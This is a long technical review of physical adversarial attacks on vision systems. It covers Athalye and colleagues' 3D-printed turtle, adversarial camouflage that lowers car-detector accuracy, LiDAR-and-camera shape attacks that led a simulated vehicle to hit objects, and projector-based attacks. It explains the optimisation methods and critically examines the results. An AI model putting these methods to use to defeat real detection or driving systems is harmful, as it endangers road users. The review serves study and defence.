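Athalye and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Making a picture robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and solid objects generally need larger changes than flat pictures. Many of their altered examples look identical to the originals, while others have noticeable patterns, although a person can still tell what the object is. They also note that EOT can fail if the permitted change is too small or the range of transformations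 is too wide. In the extreme case, where a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work.

### The ranges they sampled

The researchers drew each setting uniformly at random from a fixed range:

| Setting | Flat pictures | Simulated objects | Objects for printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
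| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
| Position | Anywhere in the frame | Shift of −0.05 to 0.05 each way | Shift of −0.05 to 0.05 each way |
| Background | Not applicable | Plain colour, 0.1 to 1 | Plain colour, 0.1 to 1 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | None | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | None | None | 0.5 to 2 |
| Each colour channel, added | None | None | −0.15 to 0.15 |
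| Each colour channel, multiplied | None | None | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | None | 0 to 0.1 |

The objects for printing had to withstand much larger colour changes than the simulated ones. The brightness multiplier alone could turn a red value of 0.4 into anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Separate errors in red, green and blue then represented the printer's inaccurate colours. Sharif and colleagues could correct for their printer's errors, but Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied between 3D prints, so they looked for a texture that would survive a range of errors. They expected that a better printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

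The distances are in the renderer's own units and cover a narrow range. The object looks only about 17% smaller at 3.0 than at 2.5. By comparison, Eykholt and colleagues photographed their stop signs from 5 to 40 feet, an eightfold range.

### Results in simulation

For the flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, gave each a random target label and tested each altered version under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the altered pictures received their target labels in 96.4% of views. According to the October version of the paper, even the least successful picture received its target label in 80.1% of views. The classifier gave the correct label in 0.9% of views of the altered pictures, compared with 70.0% for the originals under the same transformations.

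The solid objects were harder. In the final version, 200 simulated objects, each pairing a 3D model with a random target label, had a mean adversariality of 83.4% over 100 random views per object. The October version used five models with 20 targets each and had almost the same mean, 84.0%, but individual objects ranged from 0%, where the attack failed in every view tested, to 100%. Most scored high, and a smaller number did much worse.

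The classifier also mislabelled unaltered objects in some views. It labelled the unaltered versions of the October objects correctly in 84.0% of views on average, but in only 28.0% for the worst object. In one view of an unaltered turtle, it gave the correct label a probability of 20%. But it never gave an unaltered object the target label, so the altered textures caused the targeted errors.

### The turtle and the baseball

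For the physical test, the researchers had two models, the turtle and a baseball, printed using a commercial full-colour process, with help from the 3D-printing company ZVerse. They had randomly chosen "espresso" as the baseball's target label. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Printed object | Target label | Target | Other wrong label | Correct |
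|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photo, so the printing and the camera are unlikely to have caused the errors. If any wrong label counted as a success, the baseball's rate would rise to 90%.

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The textures therefore seem to have produced evidence for a group of related labels. A security system that raised an alarm at any gun would have reacted to more than the 82% of turtle photos labeled "rifle".

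Two objects are too few to show why the baseball did worse. It differed from the turtle in shape, target label and original colours, and results in the simulations had already varied widely between combinations. The photos are also a small sample. Even with 100 random views, the margin of error would be 7 or 8 percentage points for the turtle and nearly 10 for the baseball. The researchers chose their viewpoints by hand, so they do not call them random.

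### Did it work from every viewpoint?

The announcements claimed more than the measurements support. The classifier did not give the target label in 18 photos of the turtle and 41 of the baseball, and the simulated distances varied by only a fifth. Yet *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a post by the four researchers' group, LabSix, claimed that the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball an espresso "at every angle". *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, a news item from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, repeated the claim. Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* reported nearly 100% accuracy for the printed objects and said that the algorithm simulates every angle and distance.

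The October version of the paper made the same claim in the caption to its first picture of the turtle, although its results gave 82%. The conclusion of the final version makes a more careful and fair claim of success over "a variety of angles, viewpoints, and lighting conditions". In their 2019 review of the field, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues similarly judge the turtle robust to viewpoint and lighting "to reasonable extent".

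The result also depends on the classifier. Athalye and colleagues designed the textures with full access to Inception v3 and tested them on the same network. They do not report results for the printed objects on any other network, so the 82% doesn't measure how well the attack would work on a camera whose model the attacker doesn't know. The turtle also filled much of the frame, so this was a different test from having a detector search a street scene for small objects.

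The search used only plain-coloured backgrounds, but the attack usually worked in photographs with real surroundings. LabSix also showed the turtle underwater and the baseball in a mitt, and the classifier still labelled them a rifle and an espresso, which a person would not expect to see in those places. These pictures were selected and come with no success rate, so they show that the attack can work against an unlikely background, but not how often.

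The paper gives no guarantee that the attack works outside the sampled range. The turtle might still fool the classifier from twice the distance, but the search doesn't optimize the texture for that. For stronger assurance, the paper suggests modeling the expected conditions more precisely. This would help an attacker who knows where the camera is, because a narrower range of views also allows a smaller change to the texture.

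MIT CSAIL suggested that the method could make a bomb pass as a tomato, or possibly make an object invisible. The researchers tested neither, and Inception v3 has no label for an empty scene. The article containing this suggestion also says that there was no evidence of such attacks in use, and that airport scanners use X-rays, which would make it extremely difficult to disguise a bomb this way. It calls 3D printing tedious, complicated and expensive, whereas the paper calls the technology low-cost. Both can be true if the printing is cheap and most of the expense is in the skilled work around it.

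### A good average can hide a bad view

Adversariality does not show which viewpoints the attack fails from. If a turtle fools a classifier in 82% of views, the other 18% could be spread evenly around it or could all be from below. In the second case, the classifier would label most frames from a moving camera as a rifle, but none from a camera under a glass table. A majority vote over many frames, the protection that Lu and colleagues proposed, would fail for the moving camera and work for the one under the table.

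An attacker who needs to succeed in every view could design for the worst one:

maximise [the smallest log P(target | t(x′)) over all permitted t]

Suppose there are ten equally likely views and two possible textures, equally visible. Texture A gives the target class a probability of 99% in nine views and 5% in the tenth. Texture B gives it 60% in all ten. The average log-probability is −0.31 for A and −0.51 for B, so EOT selects A, which fails in one view in ten. A worst-case search selects B, because its lowest probability is 60% rather than 5%, and the classifier then predicts the target in every view.

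The logarithm gives EOT some protection against bad views. If A's probability in the tenth view fell below about 0.7%, its average log-probability would drop below B's, and EOT would choose B as well. But this protection weakens when bad views are rare. If only one view in a thousand were bad, no realistic probability in that view would be low enough to change the choice.

Optimising for the worst view also has problems. If one permitted view shows almost none of the altered surface, the attacker can't improve the score there, and the search may leave other views worse than they could be. Nobody can check every angle, and the attack may do much worse from an untested angle than from the worst of 40 sampled views. If a camera takes a single photo from an unpredictable position, the average is closer to what the attacker wants. Athalye and colleagues optimised and reported averages, and their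 photos already show that the attack fails from the turtle's worst view.

### Later use of the method

Researchers no longer have to write EOT from scratch, because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library, includes tools for this kind of sampling. Its demonstration follows Athalye's tutorial on rotated pictures.

There is no known re-test of the printed turtle or baseball on current models. Such a test would measure how well a texture made for Inception v3 transfers to a new model, which is a weaker test than an attack designed for that model. If the old turtle didn't fool the new model, an attacker could still rerun EOT with the new model's gradients.

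*Tex3D* (2026) comes closer to that stronger test, although it targets vision-language-action models rather than image classifiers. These models control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The attacker changes the texture of an object the robot must handle. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, but the researchers also 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of objects for a real robot to pick up and place. They compare these textures with flat patches as the camera angle and the object's rotation and position change. Unlike in the turtle attack, the texture has to keep working from one frame to the next as the robot's own movements change the view.

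## Painted vehicles and specially shaped objects

A car is a harder target than the printed turtle, because it is photographed from many more distances and a detector has to find it in the scene first. Researchers have mostly attacked car detectors by changing the car's paint, because reshaping the body is impractical. The goal is usually to make the detector miss the car or label it as something else.

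Most of these studies report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many of the cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A successful attack lowers the AP.

### Why a sticker on one side is not enough

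A flat sticker on a car door looks narrower as the camera moves round the car. A metre-wide sticker looks 50 cm wide from 60 degrees off to the side and 17 cm wide from 80 degrees. From the far side of the car, the camera can't see it. Averaging over many views when designing the pattern does not help there, because the gradient is zero in any view that doesn't show the pattern.

Covering the whole body removes these blind spots. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* and its supplement. They applied five attacks to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, first on part of the body and then on all of it. These are the AP values at 20 metres, averaged over four detectors and two kinds of weather:

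| Pattern | Part of the body | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| FCA (2021) | 68.9 | 46.3 |
| DTA (2022) | 66.7 | 33.5 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 60.7 | 14.1 |
| RAUCA (2024) | 49.5 | 11.3 |
| PGA (2025) | 20.7 | 5.9 |

Full coverage made every attack stronger, and it helped ACTIVE most. Lou and colleagues designed PGA, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. That could affect the ranking of the attacks, but it matters less when comparing the two columns.

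### From a learned stand-in to a full-body texture

CARLA produces a realistic picture of a painted car, but it doesn't provide gradients, which would show how each paint colour affects the detector. In 2019, *CAMOU* trained a neural network to imitate both the simulator and the detector by predicting the detection score of a car painted with a given pattern. This network has gradients, so the attacker can use it to search for a pattern with a low predicted score. The method alternates between improving the imitation and improving the pattern.

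*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm tries many patterns, keeps the most successful and recombines them. Both methods covered the car by repeating one small pattern. In its re-tests of CAMOU, *ACTIVE* (2023) used patterns of 16 by 16 coloured squares. A repeated pattern leaves the attacker few colours to choose, and the design must be the same on the bonnet and the door.

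Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, instead treated the colours of the whole body as one texture, leaving out only the glass, tyres and lights. Each step of their search works as follows:

1. Take a CARLA picture with a known camera position and use a second network to mark which pixels show the car.
2. Render a 3D model of the car with the current texture from the same position.
3. Paste the rendered car over the original one.
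4. Run a detector, YOLOv3, on the result.
5. Use backpropagation to find how each texture colour affected the detector, and adjust the texture.

The third step is a simple formula, where the mask m is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere:

picture = m × rendered car + (1 − m) × original picture

The gradient therefore passes unchanged through the car's pixels and stops at the background. To carry it from those pixels to the texture, as a table of weights did for the turtle, Wang and colleagues used a "neural renderer", a renderer with built-in approximate gradients that let it work as part of a neural network.

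The search simultaneously lowers the overlap between the detector's box and the true one, the detector's confidence that the box holds an object, and the probability it assigns to "car". A smoothness penalty discourages abrupt colour changes. The pattern fooled another detector, YOLOv5, 46% of the time when Wang and colleagues lowered only the confidence, and 88% of the time when they used all the terms.

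FCA cut the share of 3,000 simulated images in which YOLOv5 correctly detected the car from 92.1% to 32.1%. An earlier attack, DAS, which covered only the roof, bonnet and doors, reduced it to 72.6%. When Wang and colleagues extended DAS to the full body, the share fell to 60.5%, so wider coverage accounts for about 12 of the 40 points between DAS and FCA. The researchers credit the rest to their loss function, because DAS was mainly an attack on classifiers.

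The pattern worked better from some sides than others. At a distance of 10 in the renderer's units, its success rate against YOLOv5 ranged from 69% in one 45-degree sector to 92% in another. At a distance of 20, the rate was 100% in seven of the eight sectors, but this is not evidence that the pattern works better from far away, because the rate includes only cars that the detector found before the attack. The rate in the eighth sector was 87.5%, and 87.5% of 90 test images is not a whole number, so YOLOv5 must have missed some of the cars even without the pattern.

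### Better pictures of a repainted car

A car pasted into an image can lack the shadows and reflections it would have in the real scene. The search for an adversarial texture may then find one that depends on this unrealistic appearance.

DTA, published in 2022, trains a network to predict how a car in a simulator picture would look in different colours while keeping its shadows and highlights. Like CAMOU, it uses a learned stand-in, but only for the repainting, and it gets gradients from the real detector. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes DTA as more effective than earlier approaches and better at transferring to other detectors.

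DTA still covered the car with a repeated mosaic. Its designers' next method, ACTIVE, used more detailed textures and tri-planar mapping, which projects a flat pattern onto the car from three perpendicular directions. The pattern doesn't have to follow the panels of one car model, so the same design also fits other cars, trucks and buses. ACTIVE also penalises colours that stand out from the background. In 2024, *RAUCA* followed with a renderer that accounts for weather and lighting.

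A later comparison shows how much the rendering matters. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods to design patterns against YOLOv3, then tested them in CARLA under six kinds of weather, at 5 to 20 metres and from camera angles between level and directly overhead. The unpainted car had an AP of 52.5. FCA lowered it only to 49.8, while DTA lowered it to 34.6 and ACTIVE to 19.3. FCA had been far more effective in its designers' test, even against a detector it was not designed for. The two tests also used different measures and camera angles, so rendering may not explain the whole difference.

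### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

PGA, a 2025 method by Lou and colleagues, rebuilds a real car and its surroundings from photographs using a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, whereas even a good simulator shows an artificial car and street.

The technique represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs in space. Each blob is a "Gaussian", meaning it is densest in the middle and fades outwards like a bell curve. It has a position, a size and shape, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. The computer starts with a rough cloud of points, found by matching details between the photos. It renders the blobs from the camera position of a real photo, compares the result with that photo, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, it can render the scene from positions where nobody took a photo.

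To render a picture, the computer flattens ("splats") each blob onto the image and blends the overlapping ones from front to back. Suppose that a blob with a brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 0.7 at some pixel lies in front of a fully opaque one with a brightness of 0.9. The pixel's brightness is:

(0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.41

Brightening the front blob by 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.07. The slope is the blob's share of the pixel, 0.7, so the gradient can pass from the detector to the blobs' colours. PGA changes only the colours on the car during the attack and keeps the blobs' positions and shapes fixed.

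Standard Gaussian splatting lets a blob's colour vary with the viewing direction, which helps it reproduce reflections. An attack could exploit this by making a blob red from the left and green from the right, which ordinary paint can't do. PGA therefore changes only the part of the colour that is the same from every direction. Blobs below the car's surface cause a similar problem because they may show from some angles but not others. Extra penalties during the reconstruction keep the blobs close to the surface.

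PGA also works through the viewpoints one at a time, moving on as soon as the attack succeeds from the current one, so that it doesn't keep improving easy views at the expense of hard ones. Before each change to the paint, it adds faint noise to the background, chosen to help the detector find the car. The pattern has to fool the detector despite this noise, which favours designs that don't depend on a particular background. With these measures and the restrictions on the blobs, the AP of the detector Faster R-CNN fell to 3.6, compared with 8 to 10 for less complete versions of the method.

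Lou and colleagues write that the reconstruction needs only "a few images", but according to their supplement it needs 200 to 300. For a real car, they used 282 frames from a drone video. This takes much less work than building a 3D model by hand, but the attacker needs a clear view of the car from all sides.

### From simulation to a model car to a real one

Researchers usually test their patterns on a toy car, because covering a real one is expensive. Wang and colleagues printed their pattern on a colour laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photos from eight directions, at three distances and in three settings. Lou and colleagues tested both of their methods on a 1:24 model car. For one of the methods, PGA, they also put stickers on a real Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan and filmed it from a drone.

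Each cell in the table below gives the score without the pattern, then with it. For PGA and R-PGA the score is AP, and for FCA it is the share of images with a correct detection. The PGA figures are for 20 metres in sunny weather in the simulator and for one metre from the scale model, equivalent to 24 metres at full size.

| Pattern | Detector | Simulation | Model car | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
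| FCA | YOLOv5 (not used in design) | 92.1 → 32.1 | 100 → 65.3 | not tested |
| FCA | Mask R-CNN (not used in design) | 89.2 → 30.8 | 96.5 → 29.2 | not tested |
| PGA | Faster R-CNN (used in design) | 86.5 → 1.9 | 90.2 → 21.8 | 88.5 → 25.7 |
| PGA | YOLOv5 (not used in design) | 96.8 → 44.0 | 93.0 → 41.8 | not reported |
| R-PGA | YOLOv3 (used in design) | 52.5 → 2.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | not tested |

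Against the detector used to design them, the patterns worked almost perfectly in simulation but were clearly weaker when printed. For PGA, most of the drop in effectiveness came between the simulator and the model car, and the pattern did only slightly worse on the real car. This suggests a model can be a reasonable substitute for a full-sized car, although the evidence comes from one car and one detector.

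Two of the three results for other detectors hardly changed when the patterns were printed. This may be because the simulated scores of 1.9 and 2.3 partly depend on fine details tuned to one detector, which printing destroys, as it did with Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attacks. That explanation does not fit FCA's result with YOLOv5, which got much worse in print.

The camera angles also limit what these tests show about driving. PGA's simulated cameras looked down at the car at 20 to 60 degrees. From 20 metres away, even the lowest angle puts the camera about 7 metres above the car, where a drone or a camera on a pole might be, but not another vehicle. PGA reduced Faster R-CNN's AP to 21.0 at 20 degrees, the angle closest to a driver's view, and to less than 5 at the steeper angles.

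In published results, the newest method is not always much better than older ones. On the model car with YOLOv3, ACTIVE's 2023 pattern lowered the AP to 32.8, while two 2025 methods, GCAC and GRAC, left it at 56.2 and 62.7. R-PGA did best, with 28.4. Lou and colleagues report that this is 6.1 points better than the best competitor, but they compare it with RAUCA-E2E, which scored 34.5. R-PGA's lead over ACTIVE is 4.4 points.

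### Working on the hardest views

Lou and colleagues mapped the failures of three earlier methods by camera angle and found that all three failed at similar angles. Some views are hard for any pattern, perhaps because they show mostly glass, wheels and other unpainted parts. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, also found that gradients from different angles conflict, so a change that makes the pattern work better from one angle can make it work worse from another.

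Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method behind the turtle, samples all views equally. R-PGA keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and chooses the difficult ones more often:

probability of choosing view i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all views j)

With two views whose scores are 2 and 0, the search chooses the harder one 88% of the time. This moves the design towards the worst-case search that Athalye and colleagues' averaging leaves out, without the cost of looking for the worst view at every step. With equal sampling, the average AP over six detectors was 9.7 in simulation, and with this method it was 6.8. (R-PGA also separates the paint's colour from the light falling on it, so that it can simulate new lighting.)

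Better sampling did not solve the problem of unknown detectors. Lou and colleagues tested R-PGA's pattern on DINO and GLIP, two larger models they had not used to design it. DINO's AP fell from 89.9 to 74.2 and GLIP's from 93.9 to 67.5. Lou and colleagues describe this as "effectively compromising" such systems, but both models still detected the car far more reliably than YOLOv3 did.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, blame such failures on designing attacks against a single detector. They design against several at once, which they choose by comparing the detectors' gradients. If the gradients are too similar, an extra detector adds little, and if they are too different, changes that help against one detector hurt against another.

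### Shapes that fool a laser scanner

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. A pulse that returns after 133 nanoseconds has travelled 40 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 20 metres away. Together, the measurements form a cloud of points in space. Colour does not affect the travel time, so a camouflaged car produces a cloud of the same shape as a plain one, although paint can change the strength of the echo, which some detectors also use. To change the shape of the cloud, the attacker has to move the surface.

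Designers store a shape as a mesh, a set of corner points called vertices joined into small triangles. A shape attack moves each vertex i by a small displacement dᵢ. Left to itself, the search would produce spikes and folds that nobody could print, so attackers add a penalty:

minimise attack loss + λ × [sum of |dᵢ − dⱼ|² over neighbouring vertices i and j]

The attack loss is low when the detector misses the object, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If three vertices in a row all move outwards by 2 mm, the penalty is zero. If the outer two move by 2 mm and the middle one does not move, the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. The penalty is therefore small for broad bulges and dents but large for rough surfaces. A separate limit on how far any vertex can move keeps the object recognisable.

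Shape is harder to optimise than colour because pixels can change abruptly at an object's edges. As a vertex moves, a pixel near the outline may keep showing the background until the edge crosses it, then suddenly show the object. The pixel's gradient with respect to the vertex's position is zero before the jump and undefined at it. Liu and colleagues describe a common remedy, soft rasterisation, which they use in a renderer for textures. It makes the change gradual, so a pixel just outside the edge might count as 27% object and one just inside as 73%. Moving the edge then changes the pixel smoothly, which gives a useful gradient.

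LiDAR detectors pose a similar problem. Many of them sort the points into a grid and calculate features such as the number of points in each cell. This number jumps whenever a point crosses into another cell. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used smooth approximations of this step and of the sensors, so they could optimise one shape against a camera detector and a LiDAR detector together.

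Engineers combine cameras and LiDAR partly in the hope that an attacker can't fool both at once. Changing an object's shape affects both, because it moves the LiDAR points and alters the outline and shading in the camera image. Cao and colleagues designed objects, such as a traffic cone, that a driving system would fail to detect and might hit. In tests on open-source driving software, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across different object types and ways of combining the sensors. They also 3D-printed objects and showed that the attack could still work when a real LiDAR and camera recorded them.

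In a driving simulator, the vehicle collided with the object in every run. This is stronger evidence of danger than a missed detection in a single picture, because the simulation included the software that plans and steers. But it was only a simulation, and small objects are easier for an attacker to disguise than cars. If the laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they hit a surface 20 metres away about 14 cm apart, so a cone half a metre high gets only three or four rows of points. A car gets many more, and an attacker would have to reshape much of its body to affect them all.

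### Ordinary objects in unusual poses

Detectors and classifiers also fail on objects that nobody has altered. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) took 3D models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, that classifiers recognised easily in their usual positions, and changed only the pose. Inception v3, the classifier in the turtle experiment, mislabelled the objects in 97% of the sampled poses.

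Of the poses that Inception v3 got wrong, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. The detector YOLOv3, trained on a different collection of photos, failed on 75.5% of those poses. Adversarial patterns rarely transfer so well. The networks probably shared these failures because photographers seldom take pictures of buses upside down or from below, so all of them lacked suitable training examples.

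Most of those poses are rare on a street and the pictures were computer renderings, so the 97% is not an error rate for everyday use. But it shows how much a result can depend on the choice of views. Athalye and colleagues could rule out pose as the cause of their result only because they had also photographed unaltered prints.

Vehicle studies need the same control, measured separately for each view. In the PGA tests, Faster R-CNN's AP for the unpainted car was 91.3 at a camera angle of 20 degrees and 65.5 at 60 degrees. With PGA's pattern, it fell to 21.0 at 20 degrees and 0 at 60 degrees. Without the unpainted scores, the attack would look much stronger at 60 degrees, even though the pattern lowered AP by less there (65.5 points) than at 20 degrees (70.3 points).

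The comparisons above, which test each pattern against plain cars and rival attacks, also do not fully isolate the effect of the design. A detector trained on ordinary cars may do worse on any strange paint job, whether or not someone designed it to mislead. Testing a car with an equally colourful random pattern, photographed from the same positions, would separate the effect of the design from that of unfamiliar paint.

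## Changing light, and attacks made of light

A camera records the light that a printed pattern reflects, so the same pattern gives the detector different colours at noon, at dusk and under a street lamp. An attacker can design a pattern that works despite these changes, or use light to change how an ordinary object looks.

### What light does to a printed pattern

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface sends back. For a matt surface, the value a camera records is roughly:

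recorded value = clip(exposure × reflectance × light)

Exposure covers how long the sensor collects light and how much the camera amplifies the signal. The clip is there because the camera can't record anything brighter than white, which is 1. Suppose that a pattern has neighbouring squares with reflectances of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the exposure stays fixed:

| Light, compared with normal | First square | Second square | Difference |
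|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Extra light strengthens the pattern up to 1.67 times the normal level. Above that, the first square can't get any brighter but the second still can, so the pattern weakens. At 2.5 times normal and above, both squares are white and the pattern disappears.

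Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which can undo an even change in the light but not a shadow, because the whole picture usually has the same exposure. Suppose half the pattern is in the sun and gets five times as much light as the shaded half. If the exposure suits the sunny half, the difference between the squares in the shade is only 0.04, or about 10 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. If the exposure suits the shaded half, the sunny half turns white.

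Cameras also apply a tone curve that brightens dark areas. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) models this curve by raising each value to the power 1/γ. With a typical γ of 2.2, the difference between the squares is 0.13 in the sun and 0.06 in the shade. Dim light therefore weakens the pattern less in the finished picture than at the sensor, but the curve also amplifies noise in dark areas.

A glossy surface reflects some light like a mirror, which adds about the same brightness to two nearby squares in a pattern. If the squares start at 0.6 and 0.4, on a scale where 1 is white, adding 0.3 gives 0.9 and 0.7, so the difference is still 0.2. Adding 0.6 turns both squares white. These highlights shift as the camera moves, so they erase different parts of the pattern in different frames.

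Coloured light can change the red, green and blue values in an image by different amounts. Suppose two squares differ only in how much blue they reflect, 0.7 and 0.2, and a yellowish lamp gives off a tenth as much blue light as daylight. Under the lamp, the difference between their blue values falls from 0.5 to 0.05. White balance, the correction that makes white objects look white, can multiply the blue values by ten and restore the difference, but it also multiplies the noise. Cameras differ in how they set exposure, tone and colour, so two cameras side by side can record the same pattern differently.

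### Designing a pattern for changing light

The simplest way to account for changing light is to multiply the colours by random factors during the search, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle. This needs no model of the scene, but if the same factor applies to the whole object, the search doesn't cover uneven lighting, such as a car with its roof in the sun and its doors in the shade.

A renderer with a light source calculates the light on each part of the surface separately. A matt surface that faces the light receives all of it, one turned 60 degrees away receives half, and one turned 90 degrees or more away receives none. The realism of the 3D model and its lamps limits how realistic the result can be.

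R-PGA, the 2026 camouflage method by Lou and colleagues, instead rebuilds the car from pictures taken from many sides. These can be photographs of a real car, but to compare R-PGA with other methods in simulation, Lou and colleagues used pictures from the CARLA driving simulator. The colours in a picture depend on both the surface's reflectance and the light falling on it, so a recorded value of 0.3 could come from a surface with a reflectance of 0.3 in normal light or 0.6 in half the light. PGA, their earlier method, stored these combined colours in the blobs of its 3D reconstruction, so the simulated car always appeared in the light of the original pictures.

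R-PGA gives each blob an albedo (its reflectance in red, green and blue), a roughness, a metallic value and a facing direction. All the blobs share an environment map, which records the light arriving from every direction. The computer adjusts all of these until the rendered car matches the pictures. If the roof looks brighter than the doors from every side, an overhead light may be the cause, rather than different paint. This separation of paint from light is still an estimate, since a pale car in dim light can look like a darker car in brighter light.

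The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a camera position and an environment map.
2. Calculate how much light reaches each blob, both directly and after bouncing off other surfaces, allowing for anything in the way.
3. Use the albedo and the other surface properties to render the car in that light.
4. Add a background that a second network has altered to match the new light.
5. Run the detector and change only the albedo, to lower the detector's confidence in the car.

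The attack changes only the albedo, so paint can reproduce it. Lou and colleagues added the second network because the reconstruction collapsed when they tried to separate light from material in the whole scene. They trained that network on CARLA pictures, so R-PGA depends partly on simulated light even when the photographs of the car are real. Without the separation of light and material, the attack reduced the average AP of six detectors in simulation to 12.6 instead of 6.8.

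For the test on a 1:24 model car, Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 photos of each pattern, from 20 to 50 cm away. At full size, this would be about 5 to 12 metres. The table gives YOLOv3's AP, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| DTA (2022) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
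| GCAC (2025) | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| GRAC (2025) | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 |

Every pattern worked worst in low light. YOLOv3 found the plain car about equally well at all three light levels, so the light must have affected the patterns rather than the detector's general performance. GCAC was slightly better than ACTIVE in normal light but nearly useless in low light, a drop that a test at a single light level would have missed.

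R-PGA did best in each column, but its AP varied more between light levels than ACTIVE's did (17.9 points compared with 15.3), and its lead over ACTIVE was only 3.2 points in low light. The comparison supports R-PGA as a stronger pattern overall, but not the idea that separating light from reflectance makes a pattern less sensitive to light. The results for fog, darkness and other weather come only from CARLA.

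### Patterns from a projector

A projector can change an object's appearance without paint or stickers. The camera then records:

recorded value = clip(exposure × reflectance × (room light + projected light))

If the exposure and room light are both 1, projecting an extra 0.1 of light onto a surface with a reflectance of 0.6 raises the recorded value by 0.06. On a nearly black surface with a reflectance of 0.05, the same light adds only 0.005, or about one 8-bit step. If the room becomes ten times brighter and the camera cuts its exposure to match, both increases shrink to a tenth.

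Earlier projector attacks used patterns designed for one camera position, which often failed from others. Han and colleagues instead photograph the object from 18 positions under several projected patterns. They use these photos to build a model, made of flat Gaussian blobs, that predicts the camera image for a given position and projected pattern.

The search starts with plain grey light, which lets the pattern darken parts of the object as well as brighten them. At each of 30 steps, the search renders all 18 views and runs three ImageNet classifiers on them. If any classifier is not fooled with enough confidence in some view, or if the colour change is below a set limit, the search changes the pattern to fool the classifiers better. Otherwise it makes the pattern fainter.

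Han and colleagues tested the result on five scenes, with 20 new camera positions for each. In the scene with an envelope, the camera was 63 to 75 cm away and up to 57 degrees to one side. The rates below are averages over the scenes, the classifiers and three limits on the colour change:

| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA (2022), one view | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA (2025), one view | 56.9% | 18.8% |
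| *VIPA*, separate pattern for each classifier | 67.1% | 21.8% |
| *VIPA*, one pattern for all three | 74.9% | 32.0% |

A single pattern for all three classifiers did better than a separate pattern for each, even though it had to satisfy more conditions. The extra conditions may have kept the search from relying on details that matter to only one network.

The first column probably includes some errors that the projection did not cause. Han and colleagues treat the label a classifier gives most often under plain grey light as correct, and count any other answer as a success. If a classifier's answer already changed at some angles, those changes would count as successes too. This problem affects the targeted rates much less, and they are far lower.

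In three other scenes, Han and colleagues varied the number of views used in the search. With one view, the pattern produced a wrong label in 50.7% of tests and the chosen label in 10.2%. With nine views, the rates were 79.3% and 29.4%, and with 18 they were 90.9% and 51.5%. The patterns also became slightly more visible with more views, an effect the turtle's designers found too when they widened their range of views.

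The attack works less well on dark objects, such as a brown and black basketball, and on complicated ones, such as a leafy plant. If the object moves even slightly, the pattern lands in the wrong place. Han and colleagues measure visibility against the same scene in plain grey projector light, so a pattern counts as "stealthy" if it adds little to light that people can already see. All the evidence comes from indoor scenes at close range. They suggest future work on stronger attacks rather than defences, but brighter room light should weaken the projection for the reason given above.

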